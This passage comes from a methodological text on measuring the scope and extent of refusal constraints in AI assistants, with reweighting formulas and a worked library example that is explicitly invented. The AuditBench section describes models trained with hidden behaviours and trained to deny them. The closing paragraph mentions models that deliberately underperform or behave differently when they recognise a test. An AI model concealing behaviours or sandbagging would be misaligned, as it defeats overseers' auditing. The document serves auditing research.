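Here w(g) is the share of the population in group g, and d(g) is the average attributable refusal in that group. This lets the tester study the lawsuit closely without exaggerating its share of the traffic, as long as the shares are roughly right.

### Reweighting after a search

Weights can also correct a search that favours certain prompts, if the tester knows how strongly it favours them. If 10% of the prompts in a population are sensitive and refused half the time, and the other 90% are ordinary and refused 2% of the time, the true average refusal rate is 6.8%. A tester who draws 80% of the probes from the sensitive group would find a rate of about 40%.

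To correct for oversampling sensitive prompts, the tester weights each result by its prompt type's share of the population divided by that type's share of the probes. Sensitive prompts get a weight of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 and ordinary ones 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. In 100 probes, the expected 40 sensitive refusals count as 5 and the 0.4 ordinary refusals as 1.8, which gives an estimated refusal rate of 6.8%.

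Adaptive searches need a more elaborate version because the chances of selection change as results come in. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator for drawing M prompts from a fixed pool of N without repeats. The result at step m gets the weight

v(m) = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q(m)) − 1)

where q(m) is the probability with which the search picked that prompt from those remaining. If every remaining prompt was equally likely, q(m) is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A prompt that the search was unlikely to pick gets more weight, unless the search covers the whole pool (M = N). Every weight is then 1, because there is nothing to correct. The estimate is the average of the weighted results, and it is unbiased. On text-classification tasks, choosing informative items in this way typically had 25% to 50%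 less error than random sampling, so an adaptive search can improve an estimate of an average if the tester corrects for it.

The correction becomes unstable when some prompts are very unlikely to be chosen. In the 100-probe example, a single refusal among the 20 ordinary prompts adds 4.5 points to the estimate. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) found large errors when it picked a cluster of questions and then a question within it, because multiplying the two probabilities produced some extremely small values. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the probes at random from the whole population, which keeps every weight at or below five if that share is a fifth.

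Reweighting doesn't help with the crawler's results, because nobody knows the probability that the model would suggest a particular topic. The same problem arises when a person chooses topics by following hunches. Both kinds of search can find suspected refusals to confirm, but estimating extent requires a new sample.

### Probes where the model should comply

Some of that sample should be requests the tester expects the assistant to answer, such as questions about the plots of novels or the library's opening hours. Without these probes, the tester can't tell where the refusals stop or how often the assistant refuses for no apparent reason. The political experiment on Qwen3-8B, for example, had this limitation because it included no plainly innocent requests. Such requests can also reveal a constraint much wider than anyone suspected.

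If the assistant answers everything, its refusal rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of r, the chance of no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the model refuses none of 60 prompts, its refusal rate r1 is therefore at most about 5%, at 95% confidence. This limit is one-sided; the two-sided interval used in earlier examples has an upper end of 6%. Since the attributable refusal d can't exceed r1, the same limit applies to d without any comparison model.

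Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a harmful-reply rate of 1% takes 298 prompts with no harmful reply. Kaur also asks how well such a clean result distinguishes between two possible rates. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so the test barely helps to choose between them. The same arithmetic applies to refusals, so a test of ordinary size can't show that a constraint never affects ordinary users.

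These limits assume independent prompts. Sixty paraphrases of one question about opening hours show that the assistant answers that question, but they give little evidence about the rest of the library's traffic. A judge can also flag replies wrongly and spoil a clean result, so the tester should check any flagged replies by hand.

### The library estimate

To apply these methods to the library assistant, the tester sorts questions into four rings around the lawsuit against Ann Marsh, writes 100 different questions for each ring, and sends every question once to the assistant and once to a comparison model. The results are newly invented for this example, so the constraint may stop at a different point than in earlier examples.

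| Ring | Assistant's refusals | Comparison model's refusals | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's lawsuit | 96 | 4 | 92 points | 87 to 97 |
| Marsh's other disputes | 40 | 10 | 30 points | 19 to 41 |
| Other authors' lawsuits | 18 | 14 | 4 points | −6 to 14 |
| The law in general | 9 | 9 | 0 points | −8 to 8 |

With n prompts per ring, the interval is

(r1 − r0) ± 1.96 · √(r1(1 − r1)/n + r0(1 − r0)/n)

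The assistant's refusals alone suggest a constraint that covers all four rings and fades with distance. The comparison supports an effect on the lawsuit and on Marsh's other disputes. For other authors' lawsuits, the interval includes both zero and effects of up to 14 points. For the law in general, the best estimate is no effect, but the data are compatible with effects of up to 8 points in either direction. The tester should report these two rings as unresolved. If the true difference for other authors' lawsuits is 4 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,300 prompts to each model.

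Because both models received the same questions, the tester can also count the questions that only one of them refused. If the assistant's 18 refusals of questions about other authors' lawsuits included all 14 of the comparison model's, the assistant alone refused four and the comparison model alone refused none. Even this is weak evidence that the models differ, since a split of four to none in either direction would occur by chance 1 time in 8.

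The conclusion about scope depends on the threshold. At t = 0.5, only the lawsuit ring is in scope, because the other three intervals lie below 50 points. At t = 0.2, the ring of Marsh's other disputes is probably in scope too, although its interval extends down to 19 points. Repeating individual questions would show whether that ring's 30 points come from a few subjects, such as her quarrel with the publisher.

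For the extent, the tester needs each ring's share of the traffic. Suppose that 0.1% of the library's questions concern Marsh's lawsuit, 0.4% her other disputes, 0.5% other authors' lawsuits and 2% the law in general. The four rings then contribute

0.001 × 0.92 + 0.004 × 0.30 + 0.005 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.0023

or 0.23% of all questions, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.40%. Using the assistant's refusals without the comparison would give 0.53%, and simply dividing its 163 refusals by 400 prompts would give 41%. Marsh's other disputes contribute slightly more to the extent than the lawsuit does, because more people ask about them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the law in general, where the tester found no difference, because that ring has the most traffic.

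The remaining 97% of the traffic lies outside all four rings. If the tester sends 60 random questions from it and gets no refusals, attributable refusal there could still be as high as 4.9%, which would add 4.7 points to the extent, about 20 times what the four rings contribute. Reducing this possible addition to 0.1 points would take about 3,000 prompts with no refusals. The 60 answers alone don't establish that the constraint has no effect on questions about gardening books, though the tester may have other good reasons to think so. A fair report would give 0.23% for the four rings and state the limit for everything else separately.

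### Calibration on models with known constraints

The library estimate depends on the choice of questions, the judge, the comparison model and the listing rule, and errors from these sources can combine in ways that are hard to predict. One way to estimate the procedure's typical overall error is to test it on models whose constraints are already known.

Researchers who have trained such a model themselves can measure d directly by running a large set of prompts through copies from before and after the training, which gives them the true scope at any threshold. They can't use the list of training examples instead, because the scope can differ from it. Someone who knows nothing about the training then applies the black-box procedure, and the researchers compare the result with the true scope.

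The calibration gives two error rates. Suppose the true scope covers 12 of 40 prompt groups, and the procedure lists 15 groups, of which 10 are right. Five of the 15 are false inclusions (33%), and the procedure misses two of the 12 (17%). Both rates matter because a tester can lower one by letting the other rise. The crawler's test on Tulu-3 measured misses but not false inclusions. The calibration should include some models with no added constraint, where every listed group is a false inclusion, and some with a very wide constraint. It should also check whether the procedure's 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time.

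The closest thing to this so far is *AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour when asked. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, training material and concealment method.

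An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the most useful tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings of plain text, outside the usual chat format, for the tested model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activations did worse. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

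AuditBench scores whether an agent identifies a behaviour, not whether it finds how far the behaviour extends. The judge gives a yes or no for the core of the behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the success rate doesn't measure false inclusions. Of the 14 behaviours, "Animal Welfare" is the closest to a constraint. In it, the model withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts using ordinary chat, but that doesn't show whether it could have worked out if the model also withholds advice on fishing or mousetraps.

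In a separate check, the researchers did look for false leads by having a model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for odd behaviours that nobody had planted. One was real: some models continued past the end of their replies and invented the user's next message because of an error in the training data. The researchers corrected the error before repeating their experiments. The other oddities appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new replies, so most of the patterns seen in the transcripts were apparently due to chance. Held-out confirmation is meant to catch such false patterns.

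Researchers could extend AuditBench to measure extent by running the released models and the original Llama on the same large set of prompts, though only the four Animal Welfare models would be much use for studying constraints. The error rates may not carry over to a commercial model, because success differed greatly between training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internal representations, which may make the added behaviours easier to detect than ones spread more widely through a model. A calibration should therefore cover several training methods and report the error rates for each.

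### What an estimate can miss

The corrections so far mostly lower the estimate, but the result can still be too low after a tester applies them all. This can happen if the comparison model shares the constraint or the judge overlooks a polite change of subject. Three other causes involve the prompts.

The constraint may have a rare trigger. One group of AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. A refusal could be triggered in the same way. The agent rarely discovered the behaviour through ordinary chat. When it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model then invented users who worked at Anthropic. Ordinary chat services don't offer this option. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a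 thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A systematic search is more efficient if the tester can guess what kind of trigger to look for, such as the user's job, language or location.

Whole categories may also go untested. The Good-Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next prompt will reveal a new category by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of prompts so far. If 400 random prompts reveal four subjects that the assistant refused once each, the estimated chance that the next prompt will reveal a new refused subject is about 1%. But a tester who keeps checking this figure and stops when it looks low makes another selection error.

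Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper limit that remains valid whenever the tester stops. They developed it for failures of AI systems, and it would work for refused subjects too. In a simplified version, the tester picks a possible value u for the chance of something new and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each prompt, the stake is multiplied by

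1 + λ(u − y)

where y is 1 if the prompt revealed something new and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true chance is still u or more, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A stake of 20 therefore rules out u at 95% confidence. With u = 10% and λ = 1, this takes 32 prompts in a row with nothing new. Because early discoveries would wipe out most of the stake, the full method spreads its bets over many starting points and values of λ.

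Li and colleagues tried the full method on about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%, even though at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. Using an automatic judge for most labels cut the true labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943. The limit applies only to the population that the tester samples. If none of the questions come from journalists, the limit doesn't cover subjects that only journalists ask about.

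Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model could similarly answer test prompts but refuse the same requests from ordinary users, and more probes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. If the model is instead more cautious when it suspects a test, the constraint will look broader than it is. Drawing probes from real conversations should make them harder to recognise. A developer can also compare forecast refusals with those observed after release, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An outsider could ask ordinary users to share their conversations, but people who have been refused may be more likely to share.
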